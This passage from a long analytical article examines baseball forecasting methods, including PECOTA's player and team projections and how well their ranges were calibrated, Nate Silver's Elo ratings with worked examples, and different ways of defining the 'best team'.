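| PECOTA (opening day) | .069 | 1.17 |
| CHONE | .069 | 1.18 |
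| Marcel | .070 | 1.21 |

For hitters this is a tie. PECOTA did better on runs scored and runs batted in, but Wyers attributes that to the staff's estimates of playing time. In a test of 2011 hitters by RotoValue, a fantasy-baseball site, PECOTA also finished near the top, with Marcel close behind.

Luck explains why such different systems perform about equally well. One participant in Tango's discussion calculated that chance alone would give a typical error of about .074 in OPS for hitters with at least 300 plate appearances. In Silver's 2003 test, the seven systems' errors for those hitters ranged from .081 to .091, so even a perfect forecaster would have been only slightly better than the best of them. That left little room for PECOTA's use of comparable players to improve its forecasts.

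Silver's defence was partly that overall accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. Marcel's forecasts seldom depart far from what a player has already done. A system that predicts sharp rises and falls is more useful if it doesn't lose accuracy, and teams commit millions of dollars on small differences. That is a fair point, but supporting it would require testing whether the players PECOTA expected to break out did so more often than others. The most direct test of the comparables would be to run PECOTA with and without them. Participants in the 2004 discussion complained that they had seen no such test, and one of them, MGL, guessed that 95% of PECOTA's success came from being a good system of Marcel's type.

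Baseball Prospectus later sounded less sure of the comparables. A writer there said in 2013 that the list of comparable players was the column in the PECOTA spreadsheet least likely to help anyone. In 2022 the site replaced the method altogether (Brody 2022, *PECOTA 2022*).

### Did outcomes fall within the stated ranges?

Tango praised Silver for publishing ranges at all but doubted that they were right. He argued that the width of a range should depend almost entirely on playing time. Suppose a pitcher's true ERA is known to be 4.28. If he faces 1,000 batters, his actual ERA will fall between 3.56 and 5.06 about 95% of the time. If he faces 300, the range is nearly twice as wide, from about 3.00 to 5.80. Relief pitchers face far fewer batters than starters, so their forecasts should have much wider ranges. When Tango checked the Angels' pitchers, the relievers' ranges were only about a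 third wider, and for pitchers with little major-league experience the two groups' ranges hardly differed.

Another participant proposed checking calibration by counting how many players finished below their 25th-percentile forecasts, their 40th, and so on. Nobody in the discussion could run the test because Baseball Prospectus had taken the 2003 forecasts off its site. Six years later, Wyers published the test at Baseball Prospectus, using hitters with at least 300 plate appearances and pitchers with at least 70 innings.

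| Range of percentiles | Should contain | Hitters | Pitchers, by ERA | Pitchers, by FIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th to 60th | 20% | 23.9% | 18.0% | 27.9% |
| 30th to 70th | 40% | 34.9% | 29.0% | 42.7% |
| 20th to 80th | 60% | 49.2% | 37.3% | 53.4% |
| 10th to 90th | 80% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 65.4% |

(FIP estimates what a pitcher's ERA should have been from his strikeouts, walks and home runs, and so removes most of the luck and the effect of his fielders.)

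More than a third of hitters and about half of pitchers finished outside ranges that should have missed only a fifth of them. With a few hundred players, chance could move these shares by about three percentage points, so it can't explain the gap. If the results follow a bell curve, the hitters' ranges should have been about 40% wider and the pitchers' nearly twice as wide.

Wyers traced part of the problem to the comparable players. PECOTA based its ranges on how much their results had varied, but it left out some of the uncertainty about how good the player being forecast was. For pitchers, it also allowed too little for luck in whether batted balls fell for hits and in when those hits came. Some of the mismatch comes from the sample, because players who start badly lose their places and never reach 300 plate appearances. But that should have left few hitters at the bottom of their ranges,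 and Wyers found more uncertainty on the downside than the upside.

One reader thought it a good sign that so many players finished near the middle. Tango replied that a better system would have narrower ranges, but that a tenth of the players should still land in each tenth of the range. He was right, by the definition of a percentile. PECOTA's ranges were its most famous feature, and in this test they were badly overconfident.

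Wyers proposed widening each player's range according to how much data there was on him. Baseball Prospectus was still offering the ranges to subscribers as a spreadsheet in 2025, but we can't tell from the 2010 test whether they are now well calibrated.

### Statistics against scouts

PECOTA also ranked prospects, young players who had yet to establish themselves. Silver wrote about them in early 2006 in several instalments of *Lies, Damned Lies*, his Baseball Prospectus column. *Baseball America*, a magazine that relies heavily on scouts, published its own top 100 that year, and Silver compared the two lists in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Through 2011, the players on PECOTA's list had been worth 546 wins to their teams, and those on *Baseball America*'s had been worth 630, about 15% more.

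Silver concluded that the scouts added value. They had the same statistics as PECOTA and also knew things that the statistics did not record. His conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The lists shared many players, and a single star can be worth 30 wins in five years, as in the Pujols forecast, so the gap of 84 wins amounts to two or three such players.

PECOTA's best-known success on the 2006 list was Dustin Pedroia, a small second baseman. It ranked him fourth, while *Baseball America* ranked him 77th, and two years later he was the American League's most valuable player. Silver had been wary of how highly PECOTA rated him. When a reader asked in 2005 about a forecast that Pedroia would bat .300, Silver attributed it mainly to the small sample of about 175 minor-league plate appearances.

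### From players to a team

A team forecast needs an estimate of how much each player will play. For the first PECOTA standings, which Baseball Prospectus (2003) published that March, Silver combined PECOTA's estimates with local newspaper reports and his colleagues' opinions. He then filled in a depth chart for each team, a list of who plays each position and how often, and made sure the plate appearances and innings added up. The estimates were conservative to allow for injuries, and this favoured teams with good substitutes.

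The hitters' forecasts gave the team's batting average, on-base percentage and slugging percentage, and a formula turned these into runs scored. The pitchers' forecasts gave runs allowed directly. Silver added up runs scored and runs allowed for the whole league, where the two totals have to be equal, and found that they differed by only 0.4%. Pythagenport, the version of the Pythagorean formula with a variable exponent, then turned runs into wins. In 2005, for instance, Baseball Prospectus forecast that the Minnesota Twins would score 827 runs and allow 772. The exponent for that much scoring is about 1.94, which gives a winning percentage of .533, or 86 wins.

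Forecasts of this kind can differ sharply from a team's reputation. The Angels had won the World Series in October 2002 and kept nearly all their players, but PECOTA forecast an average 2003 season of 82 wins and 80 losses. Their success in 2002 had depended on a high batting average, extraordinary fielding and good hitting with runners in position to score, none of which usually lasts. They won 77 games in 2003.

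The staff's assumptions can matter as much as the player forecasts. In early 2008 the Tampa Bay Rays' forecast rose from 83 wins to 89, although their hitters and pitchers were the same. Silver (2008) explained in *Chat*, another session with readers, that the first version had assumed a defence similar to the previous year's terrible one. The second used forecasts for the fielders who would actually play, which put the defence slightly above average. The Rays, who had won 66 games in 2007, won 97 and reached the World Series.

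For its published odds that year, Baseball Prospectus had Davenport simulate a million seasons from the adjusted forecasts. A team's forecast is the centre of a wide range of possible win totals. In 1,000 simulations that Baseball Prospectus ran before the 2020 season, the Detroit Tigers won anywhere from 52 to 87 games. That is a range of 35 wins, and luck alone would produce a range of about 40 over 1,000 seasons, so those simulations seem to have included little or no uncertainty about how good the Tigers were.

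### How far off were the team forecasts?

According to Silver's summary of PECOTA's first five seasons, its team forecasts were off by an average of 5.9 wins in 2003, 7.7 in 2004, 5.1 in 2005, 4.9 in 2006 and 4.3 in 2007. He suggested that part of the improvement came from taking defence into account from 2005 on.

The later figures are too good to accept as they stand. Luck has a standard deviation of 6.4 wins over a season, and in a bell curve the average distance from the centre is about 0.8 of the standard deviation. So even a forecaster who knew every team's strength exactly would miss by about 5.1 wins on average, give or take 0.7 in any one year. PECOTA could have beaten that in 2007 only by luck. The 2006 figure also conflicts with the table of forecasts and results that Silver published at Baseball Prospectus that October, in which the average miss works out at 5.8 wins. The summary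 probably used a different calculation or a later set of forecasts.

The October 2006 table is the better evidence because it shows every team. Silver measured the errors by root mean square, for which luck sets the minimum at the full 6.4 wins.

| Forecast for 2006 | Typical error, in wins |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of strength | about 6.4 |
| PECOTA | 7.4 |
| Diamond Mind, a simulation company | 8.0 |
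| Betting line | 8.2 |
| ESPN's experts | 8.2 |
| 81 wins for every team | 9.9 |

Removing luck by the same subtraction of variances used for team records leaves errors about teams' strength of roughly 3.8 wins for PECOTA and about 5.1 for the betting line. A bettor who had followed PECOTA against the betting line would have won 21 of 29 bets. PECOTA's worst miss was the Chicago Cubs, who won 66 games against a forecast of 85. Even an accurate win total could hide large errors. The Washington Nationals won 71 games against a forecast of 70, but they scored 72 more runs than PECOTA forecast and allowed 92 more.

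The usual figure for PECOTA's average error in 2008 is 8.5 wins, from the website Vegas Watch. Bleacher Report's *MLB*, a preview of the 2010 forecasts, gives the same number for 2009 and calls it nearly double the previous season's. The 2007 figure was 4.3, so 2008 is probably the right year. The 8.5 is also more likely to be a root-mean-square error than an average miss. Forecasting 81 wins for every team would have missed by an average of 9.3, only slightly worse than 8.5, yet Vegas Watch found PECOTA the most accurate of the well-known forecasts that season. It was the least accurate of them the next year, and one season is too short to rank forecasters whose errors are mostly luck.

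PECOTA's errors tend to cancel out over many seasons. According to Baseball Prospectus, it forecast a total of 1,200 wins for the Tigers from 2003 to 2017, and they won exactly 1,200. But it forecast 55 wins for 2003, when they won 43, and 83 for 2006, when they won 95.

Fans are more likely to notice when forecasts miss in the same direction year after year. MLB.com's *This is why projections are low on Braves* lists PECOTA's forecasts for Atlanta as 76 wins in 2018, 85 in 2019 and 31 in the 60-game 2020 season. The Braves won 90, 97 and 35. FanGraphs' forecasts were also too low each time. If a forecast's typical error is 7.4 wins over a full season and each year's error is independent, at least one of the 30 teams should have a run this lopsided in about one three-year stretch out of four.

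## Rating teams: Silver's Elo system for baseball

A PECOTA team forecast is made before the season, but each game then gives new evidence of a team's strength. To decide how much each result should count, Silver used an Elo rating, which he introduced in a June 2006 article for Baseball Prospectus. He had come across a website that rated national soccer teams with the system that Arpad Elo, a physics professor, devised for chess, and he thought it could work for baseball too.

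Pythagorean records describe how well a team has played over a period, usually a season, but Silver wanted to know how strong a team was on a given day. Rosters change all year through injuries, trades and promotions from the minor leagues, so a young team may be better in September than in April, and an old one worse. Silver thought the Oakland Athletics really did play better during their long winning streak in August and September 2002 than they had in the spring.

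### The two formulas

Every team has a rating, and 1500 is average. Before a game between teams A and B, the first formula gives A's expected result:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Baseball has no ties, so the expected result is A's chance of winning. It is 50% for equal teams, 64% for a team rated 100 points above its opponent and 76% for one 200 points above. A team rated 1600 should therefore win 64% of its games against average opponents, or about 104 in a season. Silver converted ratings into records this way and called the result "Eloport".

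After the game, the second formula updates the rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The system scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0. K, which Silver called "velocity", sets how much one game changes a rating. If K is 4 and the teams have equal ratings, the winner gains two points and the loser drops two. A team that beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about three points, while the favourite would have gained only about one by winning.

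A rating that is about right tends to stay where it is. With K at 4, a team rated 1600 gains 1.44 points for each win over an average opponent and loses 2.56 for each defeat. If it wins 64 games out of 100, its gains and losses both total about 92 points. If the team is better than its rating implies, it wins more often, and its rating rises until it matches the team's strength.

### The same curve under other names

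The first formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Their model gives each competitor a positive number s and puts A's chance of beating B at

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If s is 10^(rating ÷ 400), this is Elo's formula. Baseball-Reference's *Maximum Likelihood Teams of the 2000s* uses the same curve with powers of e instead of 10 and adds a term for the home team. One point on its scale equals about 174 Elo points.

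Bill James's "log5" formula uses winning percentages instead of ratings. If A is a team that wins a share a of its games against average opponents, and B wins a share b, then A beats B with probability

a(1 − b) ÷ (a(1 − b) + b(1 − a))

For a .600 team against a .400 team, this gives 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) = .692. Their Elo ratings are 1570 and 1430, and a gap of about 140 points also gives .692. All three formulas multiply odds. The .600 team's odds against an average opponent are 1.5 to 1, and facing a .400 opponent multiplies those odds by 1.5, to 2.25 to 1. The formulas also assume that one number per team is enough.

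The methods get their numbers in different ways. Log5 takes winning percentages as given. Baseball-Reference finds the ratings that best explain all the results of a period at once. Elo updates its ratings after each game, so each rating uses only games already played.

### Silver's choices

Silver considered K, which sets how fast ratings move, by far the most important choice. The soccer ratings used a K of 20 for a friendly match and 40 for a World Cup match, but national teams play far less often than baseball teams. The United States had played 66 official matches since the 2002 World Cup, while the New York Yankees had played about 660 games. With the soccer setting, the 2005 Cleveland Indians were rated as a 100-loss team in May and one of the strongest teams in history by August, which Silver called absurd. If K is very low, the ratings barely separate the teams.

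Silver chose K by fitting it to past results. Teams rated 100 points above their opponents should win 64% of the time, so the ratings would be badly calibrated if those teams won 52% or 78%. A K of about 4 predicted games best. With that value, even an extraordinary run has a limited effect on a team's rating. Oakland's winning streak in 2002 raised its rating by 42 points, from the level of a 93-win team to that of a 103-win team.

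**Margin of victory.** Silver multiplied the change in rating by the cube root of the winning margin, so a three-run win counts 1.44 times as much as a one-run win, and a five-run win 1.71 times as much. An exponent of 1/3 again gave the best predictions. He also liked it as a compromise between win-loss records, which leave out the score, and Pythagorean records, which can give too much weight to a rout.

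The 2011 Boston Red Sox illustrate this compromise, with 90 wins and a Pythagorean record of 95. They won by an average of 4.3 runs and lost by an average of 3.5. The cube roots of those margins differ by about 7%, so their wins moved their rating about 7% more than their losses did, leaving aside the effect of the expected results. A team that kept playing like that would settle at the rating of a 93-win team.

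**Home advantage.** Silver gave the home team 25 extra points, compared with 100 in the soccer ratings. That gives it a 53.5% chance of beating an equal opponent, close to the share of games home teams had won over the previous couple of decades. Even this small bonus can change the favourite. According to Silver's second article on the ratings for Baseball Prospectus, from July 2006, the Red Sox were favoured by six points when they hosted the Yankees in 1978 in a single game to decide their division. The Yankees, who won, would have been favoured by 19 points without the bonus.

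Silver starts each team's new season with a rating halfway between its final rating from the previous season and 1500, because that predicted best. A team that finished at 1550 starts the next year at 1525, and one that finished at 1480 starts at 1490. Resetting every team to 1500 would throw away good evidence, while carrying the old ratings over unchanged would ignore that teams change more over a winter than between two games in June.

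Playoff games count 50% more, so their K is effectively 6. This choice was partly a matter of taste, and Silver said it made little difference to predictions. He was annoyed by analysts who trusted the regular season completely and dismissed the playoffs as luck, although playoff games are evidence too. Under his system, the 2005 Chicago White Sox gained 41 points on their way to the title. Teams that are out of the playoffs lose no points, because the teams still playing exchange points only with each other.

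### One game worked through

Suppose that a team rated 1550 plays at home against a team rated 1500 and wins by five runs. The home bonus makes the gap 75 points, so the expected result is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−75 ÷ 400)) = 0.606

and the gain is

4 × 1.71 × (1 − 0.606) = 2.7 points

The ratings become 1552.7 and 1497.3. The 25 points for playing at home affect only the calculation and do not stay in the rating. If the home team had lost by five, it would have dropped 4.1 points, because that result was less likely.

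We can also check the formulas against a real game. Silver reported that the largest single-game change in his database, which went back to 1960, was 8.6 points, after the Seattle Mariners lost 17–2 to Cleveland in the 2001 playoffs. Seattle had entered the playoffs with a rating of 1619. Silver's article gives no rating for Cleveland, but Baseball-Reference's *2001 Cleveland Indians* lists a Pythagorean record of 88–74, which corresponds to 1530. Larkin's *2001 Seattle Mariners* recounts that Seattle lost the first game 5–0 and won the second 5–1, both at home, before the third game in Cleveland.

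Running the first two games through the formulas puts Seattle at about 1616 and Cleveland at about 1533. Cleveland's home bonus cuts the gap of 82 points to 57, so Seattle's expected result is 0.582. The cube root of the 15-run margin is 2.47, and the change is

4 × 1.5 × 2.47 × 0.582 = 8.6 points

This matches Silver's figure. Without the playoff bonus the change would have been 5.7 points, and without the home bonus it would have been 9.1. The guess about Cleveland's starting rating matters less, since raising or lowering it by ten points changes the answer by only 0.2.

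### What the first ratings looked like

On the June 2006 list, the White Sox were first at 1573, equivalent to a 98–64 record, and the Kansas City Royals were last at 1419, or 63–99. The standard deviation of the 30 ratings is 34 points, or about 8 wins over a season. Palmer estimated the spread of real strength at 9 wins, so the ratings were at most slightly too close together, though a reader commented that the worst teams did not seem far enough from the best.

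Only three of the 16 National League teams were rated above 1500. Games within a league only move points between its teams, so a league's average rating can change during a season only when its teams play the other league, and the American League had been winning those games. A Pythagorean record can't show this because it doesn't account for the strength of a team's league.

Some ratings moved surprisingly fast. The St. Louis Cardinals fell from 1552 to 1531 in a week, equivalent to dropping from 93 wins a season to 88. A week of bad results can justify lowering an estimate, but a team seldom becomes five wins worse in a week unless an important player gets hurt.

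### FiveThirtyEight's two systems

In the notes to its baseball data, FiveThirtyEight describes two sets of ratings and admits that their names are confusing. The plain "Elo ratings", which it used for its history of every team, go back game by game to 1871 and move towards the mean between seasons, much as in Silver's original version. The more elaborate "ratings" that produced its forecasts start each season from projections and take account of who is pitching.

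According to *MLB Prediction Showdown* (2019), each team's starting rating combined its Elo from the previous season with three sets of team projections, from PECOTA, FanGraphs and Clay Davenport. The model therefore used both of Silver's inventions, with PECOTA helping to set the ratings in spring and Elo revising them after each game.

Cui (2020), in an undergraduate thesis on predicting baseball games, lists the adjustments FiveThirtyEight made before each game. The home team got 24 points. Each day of rest was worth 2.3 points, up to three days, and there was a small penalty for travel. The largest adjustments were often for the starting pitchers, based on a rolling average of their "game scores", which combine a starter's innings, strikeouts, walks, hits and runs into one number. As a result, a team could be the favourite one day and the underdog the next against the same opponent. The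 pitcher adjustment affected only that day's forecast, and the team's rating changed only after the result.

This version came closer than plain Elo to measuring strength under stated conditions, since it accounted for the ballpark, the date and part of the roster. But its ratings adjusted slowly to most roster changes. If a team lost its best hitter in June, its rating fell only as it lost games without him. FanGraphs' game forecasts, by contrast, start from projections for the players in that day's lineup.

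### What is published now

Neil Paine continues the plain approach. His *2025 MLB Elo Power Ratings, Playoff Odds & Wins Above Replacement* (2025) starts each team at its final rating from the previous year, regressed towards the mean, and uses the ratings to predict games and season win totals. In *How Many Wins Will Get You Into the 2026 MLB Playoffs?* (2026), he again ran simulations from his preseason ratings and used them to work out the chance of reaching the playoffs at each win total.

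FanGraphs publishes a modified Elo rating every week. It switched to Elo in 2024 because its old power rankings hardly reacted to change. FanGraphs explained that by September the old rankings gave far too much weight to the whole season and too little to how a team had improved or declined since March. Each spring FanGraphs also calculates an "implied Elo" from its player projections.

FanGraphs' weekly rankings use a "Power Score", which blends each team's Elo rating with its "coin flip" playoff odds to keep recent results from counting too much. These odds assume that every remaining game is a coin toss. FanGraphs regresses them by half before blending, and their weight grows during the season to at most 25%. FanGraphs' *Power Rankings Board* shows both the Elo rating and the Power Score for every season since 2015.

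The blend can change the order. These are five teams at the end of August 2026:

| Team | Record | Elo | Rank by Elo | Power Score | Rank by Power Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Brewers | 85–52 | 1578 | 1 | 1614 | 1 |
| Los Angeles Dodgers | 82–55 | 1548 | 7 | 1591 | 7 |
| Toronto Blue Jays | 68–70 | 1536 | 8 | 1500 | 13 |
| Houston Astros | 69–68 | 1507 | 14 | 1530 | 10 |
| Kansas City Royals | 62–76 | 1501 | 15 | 1448 | 18 |

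Toronto's Elo rating was 29 points better than Houston's, but Houston ranked higher because it led a weak division and was much more likely to reach the playoffs. Readers may want that from a weekly ranking, but the Power Score partly measures a team's position in the standings, so the Elo column is the better guide to strength.

Elo rated the Royals as an average team despite their poor record because they had just won 13 of 16 games. The Brewers led the next team, Atlanta, by ten points in August, which would have made them 51.4% favourites on neutral ground. Against the Dodgers they would have been 54.3% favourites. *MLB Power Rankings For All 30 Teams Entering 2026-27 Free Agency* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the Brewers finished with the best record and went 11–2 in the playoffs, but nobody could have been confident of that from a ten-point lead in August.

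Elo ratings from different publishers are not on quite the same scale. FanGraphs' spring projection gave the 2026 Dodgers 100 wins and an implied Elo of 1558. In Silver's formula, a team rated 1558 wins 94 games and a 100-win team is rated 1583, so FanGraphs must convert between wins and Elo differently. Cui's Elo model had the 2001 Mariners peaking at 1596 and gave a team at that level a 75% chance against an average opponent, compared with 63% in Silver's formula. Replacing the 400 in Silver's formula with 200 gives Cui's number, but a team that won 75% of its games would finish with 122 wins, six more than any team has ever had.

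### How Elo compares with a regressed record

Adam Dorhauer compared Elo ratings with the simpler method of regression to the mean in simulations for FanGraphs. His Elo system used a K of 4 and ignored margins of victory. His regression method added 70 games of .500 ball to a team's record.

He first simulated a team strong enough to win 95 games a season (a .586 winning percentage) and had it play 10,000 games against an average opponent. The regressed estimate wandered at first and then settled close to the truth. The Elo estimate kept fluctuating and barely became more precise after the first few hundred games.

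This happens because Elo gives every game the same weight when it is played. Winning instead of losing is always worth four points, or .00576 in winning percentage, which is 0.93 wins over a season. In the regressed record, a game's effect after n games is 1 ÷ (n + 70), so it shrinks as the season goes on. A single result moves the regressed record more than Elo for about the first 104 games, and less after that.

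The closest match Dorhauer found to an Elo rating was a regressed record in which each game counts 138/139 as much as the one after it. The correlation between this estimate and Elo was about 0.98. A regressed record of the last 104 games jumped around too much, because each game suddenly stopped counting when it became the 105th most recent. In Elo, old games fade gradually, and this fading roughly halves the regression needed, from 70 added games of .500 ball to 35.

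With those weights, the games in the record add up to 139 and make up 80% of the estimate. An ordinary regressed record reaches 80% after 278 games. Dorhauer's next simulation, in which 10,000 teams of varying strength each played 1,000 games, confirmed this limit. Elo's typical error levelled off at about the error a regressed record has after 278 games.

The limit also follows directly from the update formula. For a team near .500 playing average opponents, the formula amounts to

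new estimate = 0.99424 × old estimate + 0.00576 × result

This is a running average in which a game loses about 0.6% of its weight with each later game and has lost half after 120. In the long run, luck affects it as much as it affects a plain average of (2 − 0.00576) ÷ 0.00576 = 346 games. A regressed record is equally precise when its real games and its 70 added ones total 346, or after 276 real games, very close to Dorhauer's 278. The remaining error has a standard deviation of about 4.4 wins a season, even for a team whose strength never changes.

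Dorhauer also checked whether the estimates were biased. He compared the average estimate with the average true strength for the teams that each method rated above .500, then did the same for the teams rated below .500.

| Method | Games played | Teams above .500: estimate | True strength | Teams below .500: estimate | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 162 | .535 | .540 | .465 | .460 |
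| Elo | 1,000 | .553 | .543 | .448 | .456 |
| Regressed record | 1,000 | .547 | .547 | .454 | .454 |
| Regressed record with fading | 1,000 | .543 | .542 | .457 | .457 |

Within one season, Elo ratings change too slowly. Every team in the simulation started at .500, and that starting value still makes up 39% of the running average after 162 games. A team that wins 95 games therefore ends the year rated as an 89- or 90-win team. If it had started with the rating of a 90-win team, it would end about 3.5 wins higher. Over many seasons, the starting value fades and nothing pulls the rating back towards the league average, so Elo rates good teams about a win and a half too high.

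Real Elo systems reduce both problems. FiveThirtyEight's preseason projections gave teams a better starting value than .500, and Silver regressed each rating by half every winter, so the long-run exaggeration has less time to build up. But the starting value matters for longer than Silver thought. He wrote that most of its effect was gone by the All-Star break in July. By Dorhauer's version of the formula, 59% of it is left after 90 games. Silver's margin multiplier, which averages perhaps 1.4, makes the effect fade faster, but about half still remains. Because of the multiplier, the 278-game limit doesn't apply exactly to Silver's own ratings, which change more after each game but also use more information from it.

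Dorhauer's comparison favours the regressed record partly because the strength of his teams never changed. If strength is constant, discarding old games can only do harm. He points out that real teams do change, so giving recent games more weight makes sense, and two readers asked for simulations in which strength changes over time. Without them we can't tell how quickly the weight on old games should fall. Silver's K is some evidence, since he fitted it to real seasons, but it sets both how quickly a rating settles in April and how quickly it follows a real change in August. A record that gives old games less weight can use separate settings for the two. It can also base each game's weight on the days since it was played, so that a game from last September counts less than one from the same number of games ago in midsummer.

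Elo has a clear advantage over win-loss records because it adjusts for opponents automatically. This matters little in the regular season, when teams play similar schedules, but a lot in the playoffs. A team that wins half of its playoff games against other strong teams has done better than an average team would have, even though its record is only .500.

### Comparing great teams

People also use Elo to rank teams from different years, and this use has drawn the strongest criticism. In the Manhattan Institute's *Don't Believe 538's Football Team Rankings*, Charles Blahous, a policy analyst and football fan, imagines a football team that goes 16–0 and plays equally well every week. Its rating rises all season as evidence of its quality accumulates, though the team never improves. Part of the rating then carries over to the next season, so the second or third year of a dynasty tends to outrank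 the first.

Blahous notes that the 2013 Seattle Seahawks had a better record than the 2014 team, outscored opponents by more and won the Super Bowl 43–8. FiveThirtyEight still ranked the 2014 team higher, mainly because it started its season with an Elo rating of 1679, while the 2013 team started at 1600. Blahous adds that reversing the order of the two seasons would have changed the ranking. He concludes that Elo is a fun statistical toy but too flawed to compare great teams precisely.

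Baseball's long season weakens the effect but does not remove it. Suppose one team finished last year at 1600 and another at 1500, so they start this year at 1550 and 1500. If they play equally well, the first will still be 13 to 20 points ahead after 162 games, depending on how much margins of victory speed up rating changes. That gap equals three to four and a half wins, but neighbours on Silver's list of the best teams since 1960 are often only a point or two apart. Silver knew about this bias and said a dynasty would rate somewhat higher than a one-year wonder like the 2001 Mariners.

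In 2016 FiveThirtyEight's *The best MLB teams of all time* ranked all 2,374 team-seasons from 1903 to 2015 by a blend of each team's peak, average and final ratings. The 1939 Yankees came first, ahead of the 1906 Chicago Cubs, who had the highest peak but lost the World Series. Using three ratings makes the result depend less on the last few weeks, but the carry-over from the previous season still matters because the starting rating affects all three.

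Silver defended Elo by saying that its goal is "to be a predictive engine". He was explaining an odd result on his own list, which put the 2001 Athletics six points ahead of the Mariners, who had won 14 more games. Oakland had finished the season strongly, and Silver wrote that it went on to show more staying power. In 2002 it won 103 games and Seattle won 93. One pair of teams is weak evidence, but the principle is sound. Someone forecasting tomorrow's game should use last year's results, and should be more confident in a team that has been excellent for three years than in one that has been excellent for three months.

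The defence doesn't cover historical rankings, because a historian, unlike a forecaster, can also use games played after the date in question. An Elo rating for June 2001 leaves out a team's games in July and August, though they are also evidence of how strong it was in June. The method in Baseball-Reference's ranking of the 2000s suits historical rankings better, since it fits all the games of a period together and gives the same answer whatever order they were played in.

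## Strongest, best-performing or champion: three meanings of "best team"

In 2001 three teams had a claim to be the best in baseball. The Seattle Mariners won 116 games in the regular season. The Oakland Athletics finished the year with the highest Elo rating, 1607. The Arizona Diamondbacks won the World Series, although their final rating was too low to make Silver's 2006 list of the thirty best teams since 1960.

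Each claim uses "best" in a different sense. The strongest team at a given time is the one most likely to beat an average opponent, whatever its results so far. The best-performing team has the best results over a given period, by record or by runs. The champion is the team that wins the World Series. Anyone can look up the champion and the best record, but people can only estimate strength, so Oakland's claim is only that one rating system ranked it first.

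Silver separated strength from performance when he introduced his Elo ratings. His example at Baseball Prospectus was the Baltimore Orioles, who won 45.7% of their games in 2005. That figure was correct for the season, but he doubted anyone would have bet on them at those odds in September. He thought soccer fans found the distinction natural because national teams don't really have seasons.

The philosopher S. Seth Bordner makes a similar distinction in *'All-things-considered,' 'Better-than,' And Sports Rankings* (2016). A predictive ranking orders teams by how people expect them to do, and a retrodictive ranking orders them by what they have done. If team C beats team D, C should move above D in a retrodictive ranking, even if D would probably win a rematch.

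### Silver's list and the choice of rating

Silver ranked teams by their Elo rating at the end of the season, playoffs included. Thirty teams reached about 1580, the rating of a 100-win team. The 1998 New York Yankees came first with 1635 and the 1970 Orioles second with 1633. Silver noted at Baseball Prospectus that if the Yankees had lost even one game of that year's World Series, the Orioles would have been first. The two-point gap means very little, because in Dorhauer's simulations Elo estimates were typically off by about 4.4 wins, or some 19 rating points, even for teams whose strength never changed.

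The order also depends on the date of the rating. These are six teams from the list:

| Team | Playoff result | Rating before the playoffs | Final rating | Place on Silver's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 New York Yankees | champion | 1611 | 1635 | 1 |
| 1970 Baltimore Orioles | champion | 1610 | 1633 | 2 |
| 1999 New York Yankees | champion | 1577 | 1611 | 5 |
| 2001 Seattle Mariners | lost league championship series | 1619 | 1601 | 11 |
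| 1993 Atlanta Braves | lost league championship series | 1604 | 1598 | 14 |
| 2005 Chicago White Sox | champion | 1540 | 1581 | 30 |

No team since 1960 had entered the playoffs with a higher rating than the 2001 Mariners. Oakland, their rival, then won the first two games of its playoff series against the Yankees and reached 1624, two points above Seattle's highest rating of the year, before losing three in a row and dropping to 1607. Oakland therefore leads Seattle by both peak and final rating. Silver gave no season averages, but Seattle would almost certainly lead on those, since Oakland played much of its best baseball in the second half. He conceded that the final ratings might be misleading in this case. They fairly measure who was stronger in October but are a poor guide to who had the better year.

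FiveThirtyEight avoided the choice by blending peak, average and final ratings, but it's hard to say what the blend measures. It doesn't estimate a team's strength on any date or record its results.

Silver chose the final rating because he thought only this method properly rewarded or punished teams for their playoff results. He also argued that the end of a season determines a team's place in history. Both are reasons for honouring champions, and they make the list a poorer measure of strength. Nineteen of the thirty teams won the World Series, including seven of the top eight. Some of this is expected, since strong teams win more often and winning is evidence of strength. But the extra weight Silver gave to playoff games also helped the champions. The 2005 White Sox entered the playoffs with only the sixth-highest rating of the eight teams and finished with the highest.

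Even with that extra weight, a champion can finish below the team it beat. The New York Mets beat the Orioles in the 1969 World Series but ended the year rated 1587 to the Orioles' 1591. In 1990 the Cincinnati Reds started the World Series 69 points behind the Athletics, the largest deficit for any winner in Silver's data. They won all four games and were still more than 20 points behind. This is reasonable for an estimate of strength, because four or five games are weak evidence compared with the 162 earlier ones.

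The Atlanta Braves reached the playoffs every year from 1991 to 2005 except 1994, when a strike cancelled them, but won only one championship, and people called them chokers. Silver added up their rating changes over those 14 playoff appearances and got a total loss of 6 points, so they had played about as well in the playoffs as their ratings predicted. He thought the 1993, 1998 or 1999 team would have been in the top three on his list if it had won the World Series.

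### Teams from different eras

An average team has a rating of 1500 in every season. The 1998 Yankees, rated 1635, therefore had a 68.5% chance of beating an average team of 1998, and the 1970 Orioles, rated 1633, had nearly the same chance against an average team of 1970. We can't tell from these ratings whether the Yankees would have beaten the Orioles, because that depends on how the average team changed between 1970 and 1998. Elo can't measure that change because it only compares teams that are linked by games. Silver considered adjusting for the difficulty of each league but decided to keep the method simple.

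"The strongest team ever" could mean the team that most dominated its own time, or the team that would win if all of them could meet. Bill James Online argues that a ranking by dominance will favour early teams, because the quality of play has improved and weak competition is easier to dominate. Six of the eight teams with the best win-loss records by its measure played before 1960, roughly the midpoint of the 2,606 team-seasons in major-league history. It therefore proposes a "time-line adjustment" in favour of later teams. This seems right in principle, but nobody can check the size of the adjustment against results, since teams of 1906 and 1998 never played each other. The result of an imagined game would also depend on its conditions. The 1906 Cubs might do badly if they were brought straight to the present, and rather better if they had grown up with modern training.

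The same page scores every team from 0 to 125 on each of several measures, and the order of teams depends on the measure even before any adjustment for era. The 1998 Yankees score higher than the 1969 Orioles for wins and losses in one season, 125 to 118, but the Orioles score higher for runs scored and allowed, 111 to 109.

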